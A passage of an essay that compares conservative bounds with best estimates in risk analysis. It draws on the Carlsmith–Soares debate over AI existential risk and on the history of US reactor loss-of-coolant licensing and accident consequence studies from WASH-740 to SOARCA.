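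Carlsmith also argued, in his replies to Soares, that some claims really need several things to be true, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards get struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought the argument about AI needed at least three: advanced AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it and die as a result. Reasonable people can be unsure about each of these for different reasons. He also doubted that more than half of the risk came from scenarios that his premises missed.

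Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism. Soares thought that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, and Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising his fifth premise to link the two more closely. His report also had a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gave about 5 per cent. But he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement is only a weak check on the estimate.

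Soares gave the three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. He predicted that the six-premise version would give him a lower answer, and when he tried it he got 69 per cent. The extra steps therefore lowered his answer by 8 points, which is some evidence for the bias he described. But Carlsmith got 5 per cent from the same six premises, so most of their disagreement must be about AI rather than the number of steps. Soares could still argue that the method made Carlsmith's individual estimates too low, though these two sets of numbers aren't enough to show that.

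He suggested that a better test is to break survival into required steps as well. For example, he supposed that humanity needed at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these had probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival would be only 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith reasonably objected that people might survive without all three, just as he had admitted that a catastrophe might not need all six of his premises. If one breakdown gives a 5 per cent risk and the other gives 77.5 per cent, at least one of them is badly wrong.

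### Adding the caution once

The Safety Case Forum advises making the whole calculation cautious without making every part of it cautious. It suggests using something like the 95th percentile for about two of the factors and the mean for the rest. With the three lognormal factors above, this gives about 270 times the median dose instead of 1,000 times. That is still about five times the true 95th percentile, but much closer to it than 1,000 times the median.

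The Forum also wants analysts to label each assumption as cautious or optimistic and to run a sensitivity analysis, changing the assumptions to see how much the result changes. Labels matter because people forget which assumptions went into a number. One nuclear operator routinely produced both a worst-case dose and a best estimate, which differed by a factor of about 200 for doses from material inside the body. When the operator reviewed the best estimate, it found so many cautious assumptions that the estimate was conservative enough without the worst case. Staff may also make the opposite mistake, citing the same safety margin in answer to one problem after another until they have used it up without noticing.

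Setting an overall level of caution doesn't guarantee that the inputs will produce it. The US Environmental Protection Agency decided that no more than 5 to 10 per cent of the people who might be exposed at a Superfund site (contaminated land in a federal programme) should face a cancer risk above its goal after clean-up. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the agency's guidance then specified methods and exposure figures that distorted this aim.

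A speaker arguing for a lower bound can follow the Forum's advice by lowering their probabilities only for the premises the skeptic cares about most. In the six-premise example, lowering two premises to 60 per cent and leaving four at 80 gives about 15 per cent, well above the 5 per cent threshold. The speaker should also say which two they lowered and that their own estimate is 26 per cent, so that the listener can tell how much they conceded.

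Nichols and Zeckhauser went further and wanted to keep caution out of the risk estimate altogether. Assessors would use expected values throughout, and policymakers would decide afterwards how much to spend on safety. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The expected risk is about 2 in 100,000, which takes the worse possibility into account without treating it as certain. When independent factors are multiplied, the product of their means equals the mean of their product, so the estimate doesn't become more extreme as factors are added.

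Cautious inputs can lead people to choose the more dangerous option. In another of their examples, chemical A carries a known risk of 1 in 10,000, while chemical B has a 95 per cent chance of being harmless and a 5 per cent chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. A regulator who compares upper bounds will pick A, although B's expected risk is half as large. Lower bounds can cause the same mistake. Someone who compares a lower bound of 4.7 per cent for AI with a best estimate of 10 per cent for some other danger may prioritise the other danger, even if the best estimate for AI is 26 per cent.

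An appendix to a National Academies text lists reasons for keeping some caution in default assumptions, which assessors use when they lack data. Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves called their approach a long-range goal, because for some steps nobody can judge objectively which estimate is right, and experts have to supply subjective probabilities. This problem arises at nearly every step of estimating AI risk. Carlsmith said his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. A speaker that unsure can still give a best estimate and a range, and then say how far below that estimate the risk could be before they would stop recommending action.

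## How reactor licensing moved from conservative rules to best estimates

In 1974, US regulators wrote a long list of cautious assumptions about reactor accidents into their rules. In 1988, after years of experiments, they let plant operators use realistic calculations instead, as long as the operators worked out how far off those calculations might be.

A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) starts with a leak in a reactor's cooling system. According to the *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis*, it can be anything from a small leak to a full break of the system's largest pipe. A typical US power reactor contains tens of thousands of thin metal tubes filled with uranium oxide pellets, and water flows past the tubes to carry away their heat. Engineers call the tube wall the *cladding*. If the water escapes, control rods stop the nuclear chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive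 material in the fuel keeps giving off heat that nobody can switch off. An emergency core cooling system (ECCS) has to get water back to the fuel before the cladding overheats.

Analysts pay most attention to the *peak cladding temperature*, the highest temperature that any part of the cladding reaches. Cladding is mostly zirconium, and very hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction releases hydrogen and more heat and leaves the cladding brittle. After a large break, the temperature can peak more than once, first during *blowdown*, when the water rushes out, and again during *reflood*, when emergency water rises through the core.

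### The 1974 rule

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46) limits the calculated peak temperature of the fuel cladding to 2,200°F (1,204°C). It also limits how much of the cladding may oxidise and how much hydrogen may form. Operators have to calculate the effects of enough different coolant pipe breaks to be confident that they have included the worst.

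At first, regulators permitted only one way to do the calculation, set out in Appendix K to Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US reactors, counts about 40 required or acceptable features in it, many of which raise the calculated temperature. Analysts had to assume that the reactor had been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for instrument error, and that decaying fission products gave off 1.2 times the heat given in a draft industry standard from 1971. Together, these two factors raise that heat by 22 per cent.

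Other rules limited how much cooling analysts could assume. Water boiling in small bubbles on a wet surface removes heat very well. Once the calculation showed that this boiling had failed at some point on a fuel rod, analysts couldn't assume it restarted there during blowdown, even if the calculated conditions seemed to justify it. If the reflood water rose by less than an inch per second, they had to assume that only steam was cooling the fuel. They also had to assume the most damaging single failure in the emergency equipment.

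Regulators chose this approach because they knew so little about how a large reactor would behave. *Historical perspectives of BEPU research in US* recounts that they had relied on experience with small reactors, which didn't carry over to the much larger ones companies were building by then. NRC's *Item C-4* similarly explains that the required conservatisms were meant to cover uncertainties in the data of the time.

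For a regulator in that position, fixed prescriptions have advantages. A reviewer can check that an analyst multiplied the decay heat by 1.2 without knowing the true decay heat, and a company that wants a lower calculated temperature can't choose a smaller multiplier. Where Appendix K left a choice, it often required analysts to look for the worst result. For the flow out of the break, they had to try at least three values of a discharge coefficient, and if the results suggested that an even lower value would give a higher temperature, they had to extend the range until they found the maximum. If the combined margin is large enough, the plant is safe even when the calculation gets the course of the accident wrong, but in 1974 nobody could measure that margin.

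### What the experiments found

The best-known experiments took place at the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) facility in Idaho, a small working reactor built for accident tests. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) describes the facility's first two large-break tests with the nuclear core producing power. Both imitated the complete severing of a main inlet pipe. In the first, in December 1978, the cladding temperature peaked at 789 kelvin (about 960°F). The second, in May 1979, used a higher power, and the cladding peaked at 914 kelvin (about 1,185°F), roughly 1,000°F below the limit.

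The computer model had predicted the initial rise in temperature but not the rewetting that followed. About eight seconds after the break, water had wetted the cladding again throughout the core, and the cladding had cooled to the boiling point of the surrounding water. Appendix K required analysts to leave this effect out during blowdown. Leach and Linebarger's colleagues adjusted the model until it reproduced the rewetting in the first test, then used it to predict the second. The adjusted model predicted the peak temperature more closely but missed the rewetting again.

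In 1979, even a model intended to be realistic was too pessimistic, and nobody could fully explain why. Leach and Linebarger applied the version that fitted the first test to a full-size commercial plant, and it gave lower temperatures than it had for LOFT. They concluded that Appendix K was considerably more conservative than people had thought.

There were two good reasons to doubt this. The thermometers were attached to the outside of the cladding, where they might have acted like cooling fins, and the early rewetting might have depended on how the researchers ran the pumps. Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989) examined both in *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*. Separate tests showed that the rewetting was real, although the thermometers did lower the first peak somewhat, and nobody had yet settled how much to correct for this. The early rewetting did depend heavily on the pumps.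 It didn't happen in two later tests, in which the researchers stopped the pumps almost at once and disconnected them from the flywheels that would have kept them turning. The peak in one of these tests, L2-5, was about 1,480°F, which was about 300°F higher than in the May 1979 test but about 700°F below the limit. Modro and colleagues found that temperatures stayed well below the limit in all the large-break tests, and that the core's response was much less severe than people had first expected.

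Calculations gave similar results. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes a 1977 study that started from a conservative calculation and removed five of the cautious assumptions one by one, including those on decay heat and the reaction between metal and water. The peak temperature during reflood fell by about 700°F, while the blowdown peak hardly changed, so Appendix K's margin was much larger for reflood.

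### The 1988 rule

The new rule appeared in the Federal Register (1988), the US government's official journal. It kept the 2,200°F limit and changed how operators could show that they met it. They could now use a model that described the accident realistically, provided they compared it with experiments, estimated its uncertainty, and showed with a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. The NRC accepted 95% as a high enough probability. Operators could also keep using Appendix K indefinitely.

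Much of the motive was economic. The high temperatures calculated under Appendix K limited the power at which some plants could run. The NRC estimated that a 5 per cent power increase would be worth $18 million to $127 million per plant over the plant's remaining life. One commenter objected that the change was illegal because its only purpose was to save money, and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC replied that the large conservatisms had "served the public well in 1974", when uncertainty was great, but that safety factors should shrink as uncertainty does. It also argued that work on needless margins took resources away from improving safety elsewhere, though it admitted that this benefit was hard to quantify.

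The NRC also had a more concrete safety argument, that the conservative cooling calculations were making a different kind of accident harder to prevent. Over the years, neutrons from the core make a reactor's steel vessel more brittle, and a sudden rush of cold water can then crack it. Fuel designers can protect the vessel by moving power away from the edge of the core, but this makes the middle hotter, and the calculations limited how hot the middle could be.

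*Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment* (Glaeser, 2010) reports that once realistic calculations revealed the margins, many US utilities applied to raise their reactors' power. Plants that did so would run closer to the 2,200°F limit. The NRC considered the added risk negligible because large breaks are so unlikely that the choice of method has little effect on public risk. That is a fair defence of the change, but it also means that replacing Appendix K couldn't have made the public much safer from large breaks.

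### How best estimate plus uncertainty works

The NRC and its contractors had to show that the new kind of calculation was possible. Their method has fourteen steps, and Boyack and colleagues describe testing it on a large break in a common type of Westinghouse reactor.

The analysts first rank the physical processes in the accident, because studying all of them in detail would cost too much. In the trial, experts gave high ranks to several, including the flow out of the break, the heat stored in the fuel and the behaviour of the pumps when steam mixes with the water.

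Next they freeze the computer code, so that nobody can alter it after seeing the results, and check it against experiments of several sizes, since a code that works for a small model may fail for a real plant. In the trial, the code let too much emergency water reach the bottom of the vessel in small-scale tests and too little at full scale.

Each important input that remains uncertain, such as how well the fuel conducts heat, then gets a range and a probability distribution. The analysts run the code with different combinations of inputs to see how the peak temperature changes. In the trial they used 184 calculated temperatures to fit simple formulas that imitated the code, and drew 50,000 random samples from the formulas. Finally, they add separate allowances for anything the sampling left out, and report a high percentile. The trial gave these temperatures, in °F:

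| | Blowdown | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from sampling | 1,162 | 978 | 758 |
| 95th percentile from sampling | 1,447 | 1,399 | 1,336 |
| Separate allowances | 110 | 84 | 236 |
| Mean, with allowances | 1,272 | 1,062 | 994 |
| 95th percentile, with allowances | 1,557 | 1,483 | 1,572 |

The figure to compare with the limit is 1,572°F, which leaves a margin of more than 600°F. It comes from the second reflood peak, which has the lowest mean of the three peaks but a larger allowance, because the later stages of the accident are harder to predict. Of that allowance, 160°F was for an error in the code that made it underpredict the fuel temperature.

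### Why 59 runs are enough

Many later methods run the code itself on random inputs instead of using the fitted formulas. They rely on a 1941 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks that gives the smallest number of runs an analyst needs. According to Glaeser, the German reactor safety organisation GRS was the first to propose this use of it.

Suppose an analyst picks all the uncertain inputs at random, runs the code, and repeats this *n* times. Let *T* be the temperature that 95 per cent of all possible runs would not exceed. Each run has a 0.95 chance of coming out at or below *T*, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95ⁿ. The chance that at least one run, and therefore the highest, comes out above *T* is:

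1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 0.949 with 58 runs, just short of 0.95, and 0.9515 with 59. An analyst who makes 59 runs and reports the highest temperature can therefore be 95 per cent confident that it is above *T*.

Engineers call this a 95/95 result. The first 95 is the percentage of possible runs that the reported temperature should cover, and the second is how often the procedure achieves that coverage. If a hundred analysts each made 59 random runs, about 95 of them would report a temperature that covered at least 95% of possible runs. The required number of runs doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs, so 59 runs are enough for five inputs or for fifty.

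The highest of 59 runs is usually well above *T*. On average it exceeds about 98 per cent of possible results, so the method is still somewhat conservative. An analyst who does 93 runs may report the second-highest result with the same confidence, and that result is less likely to overshoot *T* by a wide margin.

Equivalently, according to Glaeser, if all 59 runs stay below 2,200°F, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of possible runs would too. The same reasoning works for several limits at once, as long as every run meets all of them.

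These percentages apply to the code and the analyst's chosen inputs, not to the chance that a real reactor would stay below the reported temperature. Glaeser stresses that the ranges of the inputs affect the answer much more than the shapes of their distributions do, so analysts have to justify the ranges carefully. The method is also easier to manipulate than a fixed prescription. If an analyst secretly made three sets of 59 runs and reported the set with the lowest maximum, the chance that the reported figure was below *T* would rise from about 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

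### The case against each method

The Safety Case Forum warns that a method can be so conservative that "important safety issues may be masked". The 1988 rule dealt with an example, the Dougall-Rohsenow equation, which Appendix K had listed for calculating how quickly steam and water carry heat away from very hot cladding. Later research showed that the equation overestimated the cooling under some conditions, an error in the unsafe direction. The NRC removed the equation from the list but let operators who already used it keep using it, because their calculations were still very conservative overall.

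The large margin had made it easy to tolerate an unsafe equation, and it had also protected plants from the consequences. An operator who had removed the other cautious assumptions without knowing about this error would have had less protection. The NRC recognized the danger and withdrew permission to use the equation from anyone whose changes lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more.

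The rule also guarded against hidden errors by requiring an operator who finds mistakes in a calculation to add up their sizes and ignore their directions. If one mistake had raised the calculated peak temperature by 40°F and another had lowered it by 40°F, the net effect would be zero, but the total would be 80°F. A total over 50°F requires a report within 30 days.

Conservatism can also draw attention to the wrong accident. The largest breaks gave the highest calculated temperatures, so they determined whether a plant met the rule, although smaller breaks were more probable. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was a small loss of coolant through a valve that stuck open. Afterwards, regulators asked the industry for more realistic models of small breaks, and LOFT moved on to small-break tests. Leach and Linebarger found that the codes were less advanced for small breaks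 than for large ones. Appendix K covered small breaks too, so it would be too much to blame it for the accident. But deciding which accidents to prepare for requires knowing which are likely, and a search for the highest temperature doesn't provide that.

The Safety Case Forum describes other harms. An exaggerated estimate of an accident dose can lead a plant to order extra inspections, which may expose maintenance workers to more radiation than the inspections prevent. It can also delay the dismantling of an old plant, which prolongs the hazard. And if a plant's operators find its safety case unbelievable, they have less reason to take the real warnings in it seriously.

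Best estimates need data, and in 1974 much of it didn't exist. LOFT alone took nine years and 44 experiments. Glaeser notes that even with good data, teams using the same code can get different answers because they divide up the plant model differently or choose different code options.

A harder problem is that analysts can't include a failure they haven't thought of. Lochbaum (2000) made this objection in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* to the studies that estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged. He was a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry. He pointed out that these studies assumed that ageing did no damage, that workers made far fewer mistakes than the record showed, and that plants had no design faults, although operators reported hundreds every year. The results were therefore too optimistic.

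Risk estimates for similar plants also varied more than they should have. The Callaway and Wolf Creek plants were built as twins, but some events were estimated to be 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. The Watts Bar plant was first estimated to be 13 times more likely to have an accident than its sister plant, but only twice as likely after recalculation.

Lochbaum was writing about the probability of accidents, while cooling calculations assume an accident has happened. Part of his objection still applies, because 59 random runs can't reveal a failure that nobody put into the code. Appendix K has the same weakness, since it covers only one failure in the emergency equipment. Its extra margin might absorb an omission, as it did with the faulty equation, but nobody can say in advance how large an omission it would absorb. A margin of a few hundred degrees would not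 help much if the whole emergency system failed.

Some regulators have combined a realistic code with conservative starting conditions. Glaeser compared this approach with a full uncertainty analysis for a large German reactor. The combined approach covered the highest temperature, mainly because it used very cautious values for two properties of the fuel. At other times during the accident, its temperatures fell below the 95/95 limit, so the cautious inputs had not made up for errors in the model at every stage.

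Regulators still accept several methods. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, US operators can use either a realistic model that accounts for its uncertainty or Appendix K. Since 2000, Appendix K has allowed operators to use less than the 2 per cent margin on power if they can show that their instruments are accurate enough. International guidance also accepts the mixed approach, though Glaeser says the US does not. By 2010, about seven countries, including the US, Spain and South Korea, were using best estimate plus uncertainty in licensing.

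### Is the limit met, or what will happen?

For the Westinghouse reactor in the trial, the cladding temperature limit is 2,200°F, the 95th percentile is 1,572°F, and the highest mean is 1,272°F. A regulator deciding whether to license the plant needs to know that the 95th percentile is below the limit. An engineer who wants to know how hot the cladding will probably get should use the mean. So even under the newer method, the licensing decision depends on an upper bound 300°F above the best estimate.

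An Appendix K result is even further from a forecast. If the result is 2,150°F, the plant meets the limit, but nobody should expect the cladding to get that hot. If it is 2,250°F, the operator has failed to show that the plant is safe enough, but the plant may still be safe enough, and a more realistic calculation might well settle the matter. Nobody can use these results to rank two plants, because the hidden margins may differ.

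People who focus on the limit can stop asking what will happen. Lochbaum quotes Robert Bernero, an NRC official, who said in 1983 that the nuclear community had "got hung up" on using risk studies to judge plants against safety goals. Bernero thought this came at the expense of using the studies to manage risks, even though that work had anticipated an accident like the one at Three Mile Island.

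An advocate who argues that AI risk is at least a certain level is also answering a question about a limit, which is whether the risk exceeds the decision threshold. A listener who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is has to ask for the advocate's best estimate.

Reactor analysts moved to best estimates after years of experiments, including several simulated pipe breaks in a small working reactor. Nobody can run tests like that for an AI catastrophe, so the advocate can't copy the analysts completely. In this respect the debate about AI is closer to reactor licensing in 1974 than in 1988, which is a good reason to keep using bounds. But the advocate can still give the threshold, the realistic estimate and its uncertainty as separate numbers, as the 1988 rule required operators to do.

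## Reactor accident studies whose worst cases were read as forecasts

Most readers of a licensing calculation are engineers who know it isn't a forecast. Estimates of how many people a reactor accident could kill have had a much wider audience. Between 1957 and 2012 the US government paid for four well-known studies of this kind. Newspapers and campaigners seized on the worst cases in two of them, and both times officials later ordered a new study, partly to replace the frightening numbers.

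### WASH-740 and its unpublished update

In 1957 Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, which would limit what the nuclear industry had to pay after an accident, and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared an estimate, known as WASH-740, for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes its worst accident as a sudden loss of coolant combined with the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment, the structure meant to keep radioactive material in. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an antinuclear newsletter, the hypothetical reactor was also 30 miles upwind of a major city. On these assumptions, an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

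The AEC polled experts about the probability of a major accident and called it "exceedingly low", roughly one in a million per reactor per year. It also admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) adds that some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that the probability could be worked out. Multiplying the worst case of 3,400 deaths by one in a million gives an average of about one death per reactor every 300 years. But the 3,400 was calculated while the probability came from a poll, so it isn't surprising that people remembered the 3,400.

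Time magazine later described WASH-740 as "full of careful qualifications", but judged that its worst-case example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC in the 1970s, called the study an "albatross around our necks".

In 1964 the congressional committee in charge of atomic energy asked for an update. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, warned that the same methods might give even larger numbers for larger reactors. One committee member still expected a better result, because newer plants had better containment and safety systems. Pittman was right, and the new worst case was perhaps 45,000 deaths. The bigger reactors held more radioactive material, and improving safety systems does little to lower an estimate that assumes they fail.

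The AEC then looked for a probability that would put the 45,000 in context. A contractor estimated from the little operating data available that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that could mean two a year. A second estimate, based partly on judgment, put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. Even at the pessimistic end of that range, Wellock notes, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and the AEC's staff decided they were useless.

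The AEC didn't publish the update. It refused requests from antinuclear groups and Senator Mike Gravel, and gave in only in 1973, when a lawyer for the groups threatened to sue.

### WASH-1400

By then a replacement, WASH-1400, was under way. The AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities of major accidents as well as their consequences. His team of nearly 60 used fault trees, diagrams that show how failures of pumps, valves and power supplies can combine to disable a system. From the failure rate of each part, analysts can work out how often the whole system will fail.

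Some of the people paying for Rasmussen's study already knew what they wanted it to show. According to a staff member's notebook, the AEC's general manager hoped it would "bury WASH-740". James Ramey, a commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power, said he would oppose the study if it showed a single death. He dropped his opposition in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated that the worst case would kill 1,400 people soon after the accident and would happen once in 10 billion years. Rasmussen's team had done hardly any of the fault-tree work by then.

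The draft of the Reactor Safety Study came out in August 1974. Its estimate of the consequences of an accident was reassuring, but it put the chance of one at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, about 60 times the one in a million that regulators had been assuming. For 100 reactors, that is one accident about every 170 years. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once. Much less came from the huge pipe breaks that had worried regulators most. The AEC had wanted good publicity, so the bad news in the draft is a reason to think that Rasmussen's team hadn't simply produced the result the agency wanted.

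Most of the misreading came from the executive summary, which compared reactor accidents with plane crashes and other familiar dangers whose frequencies were far better known. Ray told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. Poker odds can be calculated exactly, so the comparison implied a precision that Rasmussen had warned at the start his results would lack.

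In 1977 the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, asked seven experts led by the physicist Hal Lewis to review Rasmussen's study. They praised its fault trees and recommended using such methods in regulation, but found that Rasmussen's team had underestimated the uncertainty in its results and that the summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it didn't regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The NRC still thought the study contained important insights, but the New York Times headline was "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study".

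Two months later, a small leak and several human errors melted part of the core at Three Mile Island, the kind of accident that WASH-1400 had identified as important. Robert Budnitz, one of the seven reviewers, later said that the study's frequencies had turned out "more or less right". The AEC had tried to replace a worst case that had no usable probability with a best estimate, but it presented that estimate with far too much confidence, which gave the public reason to doubt the estimate as well.

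### The 1982 siting study

In 1980 the NRC began work on new rules about where companies could build reactors. It asked Sandia National Laboratories to find out how much weather, population and evacuation plans affected the harm from an accident. To compare sites, *Technical Guidance for Siting Criteria Development* (Aldrich, Sprung and colleagues, 1982) modeled the same hypothetical reactor at each of 91 real sites. The hypothetical reactor produced 1,120 megawatts of electricity, while the real ones ranged from 50 to 1,285.

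They then assumed that an accident had already happened and modeled five sizes of release. In the largest, called SST1, the core melted, every safety system failed and the containment was breached. The NRC wrote that such a release would be roughly a million times the one from Three Mile Island. SST1 was the only release that caused many early deaths (from radiation soon after the accident, not from later cancers), so they used it for most of their comparisons of emergency plans.

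For each site, a computer program simulated many weather conditions and produced an average and a peak. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Description of Risk and Risk Extremes in Sandia Siting Study* (1982) includes a page of the output for the Allens Creek site. If an SST1 release happened there, the chance of any early deaths was about 11 per cent. The mean was 31 deaths, and the peak was about 7,400, with a probability of roughly 1 in 40,000. The median and mode were zero.

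Peaks like this usually occurred when rain washed the radioactive plume down onto a populated area. The Allens Creek peak is so unlikely that it adds less than 0.2 deaths to the mean of 31.

On 1 November 1982, the Washington Post published the peak figures for each plant. A copy of the table from CCNR, a Canadian antinuclear group, lists 2,100 peak early deaths for one Arkansas reactor and 19,000 for one at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. Nuclear Monitor gives 100,000 for the Salem plant. CCNR's copy has columns for deaths, injuries, cancers and property damage, but none for probability.

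Sandia National Laboratories left the peak results out of its draft because it thought they had no practical significance. The Washington Post took them from raw computer output that Sandia had given the NRC the year before. In a letter to the NRC's chairman on 12 November, *Comments on Washington Post / Wire Service Reports* (1982), Sandia complained that reporters had seriously misinterpreted its work. It said that its inputs were mostly conservative, in the engineer's sense of overestimating harm, so nobody should present the results as its "most realistic assessment" of an accident.

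According to the letter, the assumed release might be ten or more times too large. Early deaths happen only above a certain radiation dose, so a tenfold cut in the release would reduce the mean number of early deaths by a factor of a hundred or more. Overestimating one input out of caution could therefore lead to a much larger overestimate of early deaths.

The NRC's staff had explained the probability of a peak to the commissioners two days earlier:

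| Event | Chance, given the event above | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| The core melts | – | 1 in 10,000 |
| A large release follows | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least one person dies early | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| The worst weather coincides with the worst wind direction | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Bernero (1982), in *Transmittal of Information on Sandia National Labs' Siting Guidance Study*, combined the last two steps, multiplying 1 in 10,000 for the melt by 1 in 10 for the large release and 1 in 10,000 for the worst weather and population. The result was again one in a billion. Sandia pointed out that a billion years is about a fifth of the age of the Earth.

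The Post also mistakenly reported that the worst accident at Indian Point 3, near New York City, would cause about $300 billion in damage. That figure came from a different Sandia draft and was scaled to cover the plant's remaining 34 years. Readers were supposed to multiply it by the yearly chance of the accident, 1 in 100,000, to get an expected cost of about $3 million over those years. If Sandia didn't discount future costs, dividing the $300 billion by 34 gives an average of about $9 billion for a single accident. The Post's table labeled these numbers "scaled financial consequences", a term readers were unlikely to understand.

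The final version of the siting study came out after the Post's article. Its foreword says that the results don't represent the risk of nuclear power and that people should quote the numbers only with their probabilities. Bernero also put the raw output in the NRC's public document room, with a warning that it was "prone to misuse", but by then the table had been in the newspapers for two weeks.

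### Replacing the old numbers

In May 2007 the NRC announced the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, or SOARCA. Farouk Eltawila, a senior NRC official, said the old studies were "so conservative that their predictions are not useful" for guiding policy, and that people had often misused them. SOARCA would use best estimates instead.

The final version, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report*, appeared in November 2012 and covers two plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia. The analysts picked accidents with at least a one in a million chance per year of damaging the core. The cut-off was one in 10 million for accidents in which radioactive material could escape the containment early. They also included one even rarer accident at Surry because earlier work had found it important.

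Most of the accidents began with an earthquake that cut off the plant's electricity. The team modelled each accident twice, with and without the emergency equipment that plants had to add after the terrorist attacks of 2001. The harsher results, without that equipment, are the fairer ones to compare with 1982:

| | 1982 study, SST1 release | SOARCA, without the added equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths, Peach Bottom | 92 | 0 |
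| Early deaths, Surry | 45 | essentially 0 |
| Share of the core's caesium released | 67% | mostly 0.5 to 2% |
| Share of the core's iodine released | 45% | mostly 0.5 to 2%, but 16% in one accident |
| Time before the release | 1.5 hours | 3.5 to 45 hours |

The 92 and 45 appear to be the averages over different weather conditions that Aldrich and colleagues tabulated for every site, not the peaks from the newspaper. So SOARCA's results differed even from the milder 1982 numbers.

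The difference arises partly because the 1982 team assumed that everything failed, while the SOARCA team studied the more likely severe accidents, and partly because analysts now knew more about how accidents develop. In the new model, if a tube burst in one of Surry's steam generators during a blackout, another pipe would fail soon afterwards inside the containment, so the containment would trap most of the radioactive material. Analysts had long believed that such a burst would cause a large, early release.

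Estimates of cancer deaths fell by less than estimates of early deaths. *NRC report downsizes estimates of deaths from nuclear plant meltdown* (Yirka, 2011) gives figures from a draft that the Union of Concerned Scientists had obtained. For people within ten miles of a meltdown, the estimated chance of a resulting cancer fell from 1 in 167 to 1 in 4,348, a factor of 26. Within fifty miles, it fell by a factor of three, from 1 in 2,128 to 1 in 6,250, or from about 470 cancers per million people to 160. Someone who heard only that estimated early deaths had fallen from 92 to zero would get too optimistic an impression.

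The NRC meant the new projections as best estimates of the harm from an accident with a complete blackout and a meltdown. Yirka also wrote that they were based on "best-case scenarios", as if they showed the least harm an accident could do.

Nuclear Monitor had called the project "WHITEWASH-2007" within two weeks of the announcement, and predicted that the NRC would revise the casualties downward. There were no results yet, so this was a charge about motives. *Peer Review of the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analysis (SOARCA) Project* (Canavan, Clement and colleagues, 2010), a draft review by outside experts, gives the charge some support. It says that the project was meant to reduce "excessive conservatisms", and that one anticipated result was a major change in how the public saw reactor safety. It is a bad sign to have a public effect in mind before a study is finished, but the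 AEC had similar hopes for WASH-1400, and Rasmussen's team still reported a much higher chance of an accident than the AEC expected.

Canavan worried more specifically that several less likely accidents the team left out might together add to the risk, and that some could have worse consequences than the ones it studied. The NRC accepted that SOARCA didn't cover every accident, and advised caution about any estimated risk below 1 in 10 million per year. The Fukushima accident happened when the work was nearly finished, and the NRC added an appendix comparing it with SOARCA. The NRC found many similarities to some of the accidents studied for Peach Bottom, but also many differences.

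### When people need the worst case

Congress had a good reason to ask for a worst case in 1957, because legislators who limit what a company must pay need to know how much damage might go unpaid. According to Nuclear Monitor, the Price-Anderson Act set the limit at $560 million, 8 per cent of the $7 billion worst case in WASH-740. An average over all possible accidents would not have shown that gap.

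The NRC used extreme figures for the same purpose in December 1980, when it wrote to a Senate committee about changing the limit. For accidents with a yearly chance of one in a million per reactor, it gave a range of 0 to 5,000 early deaths and $2 million to $2 billion of property damage. At one in a billion, the ranges were 700 to 50,000 deaths and $8 billion to $100 billion. This presents a worst case much better than the Post's table does, because readers see the one-in-a-billion chance next to the 50,000 deaths.

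Emergency planners can't rely on averages either. Aldrich and colleagues estimated that an SST1 release would, on average, cause early deaths within about 5 miles of the reactor. In the worst 1 per cent of cases, early deaths could happen beyond about 15 miles, and the greatest calculated distance was just under 25 miles. A planner who prepared only for the average would have no plan for some of the people at risk in the worst cases. Education Week's *Predicting Nuclear-Reactor Accidents* (1982) notes that planners have to prepare for the worst without knowing whether they will need the plans tomorrow or ever.

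### Misreading and distrust

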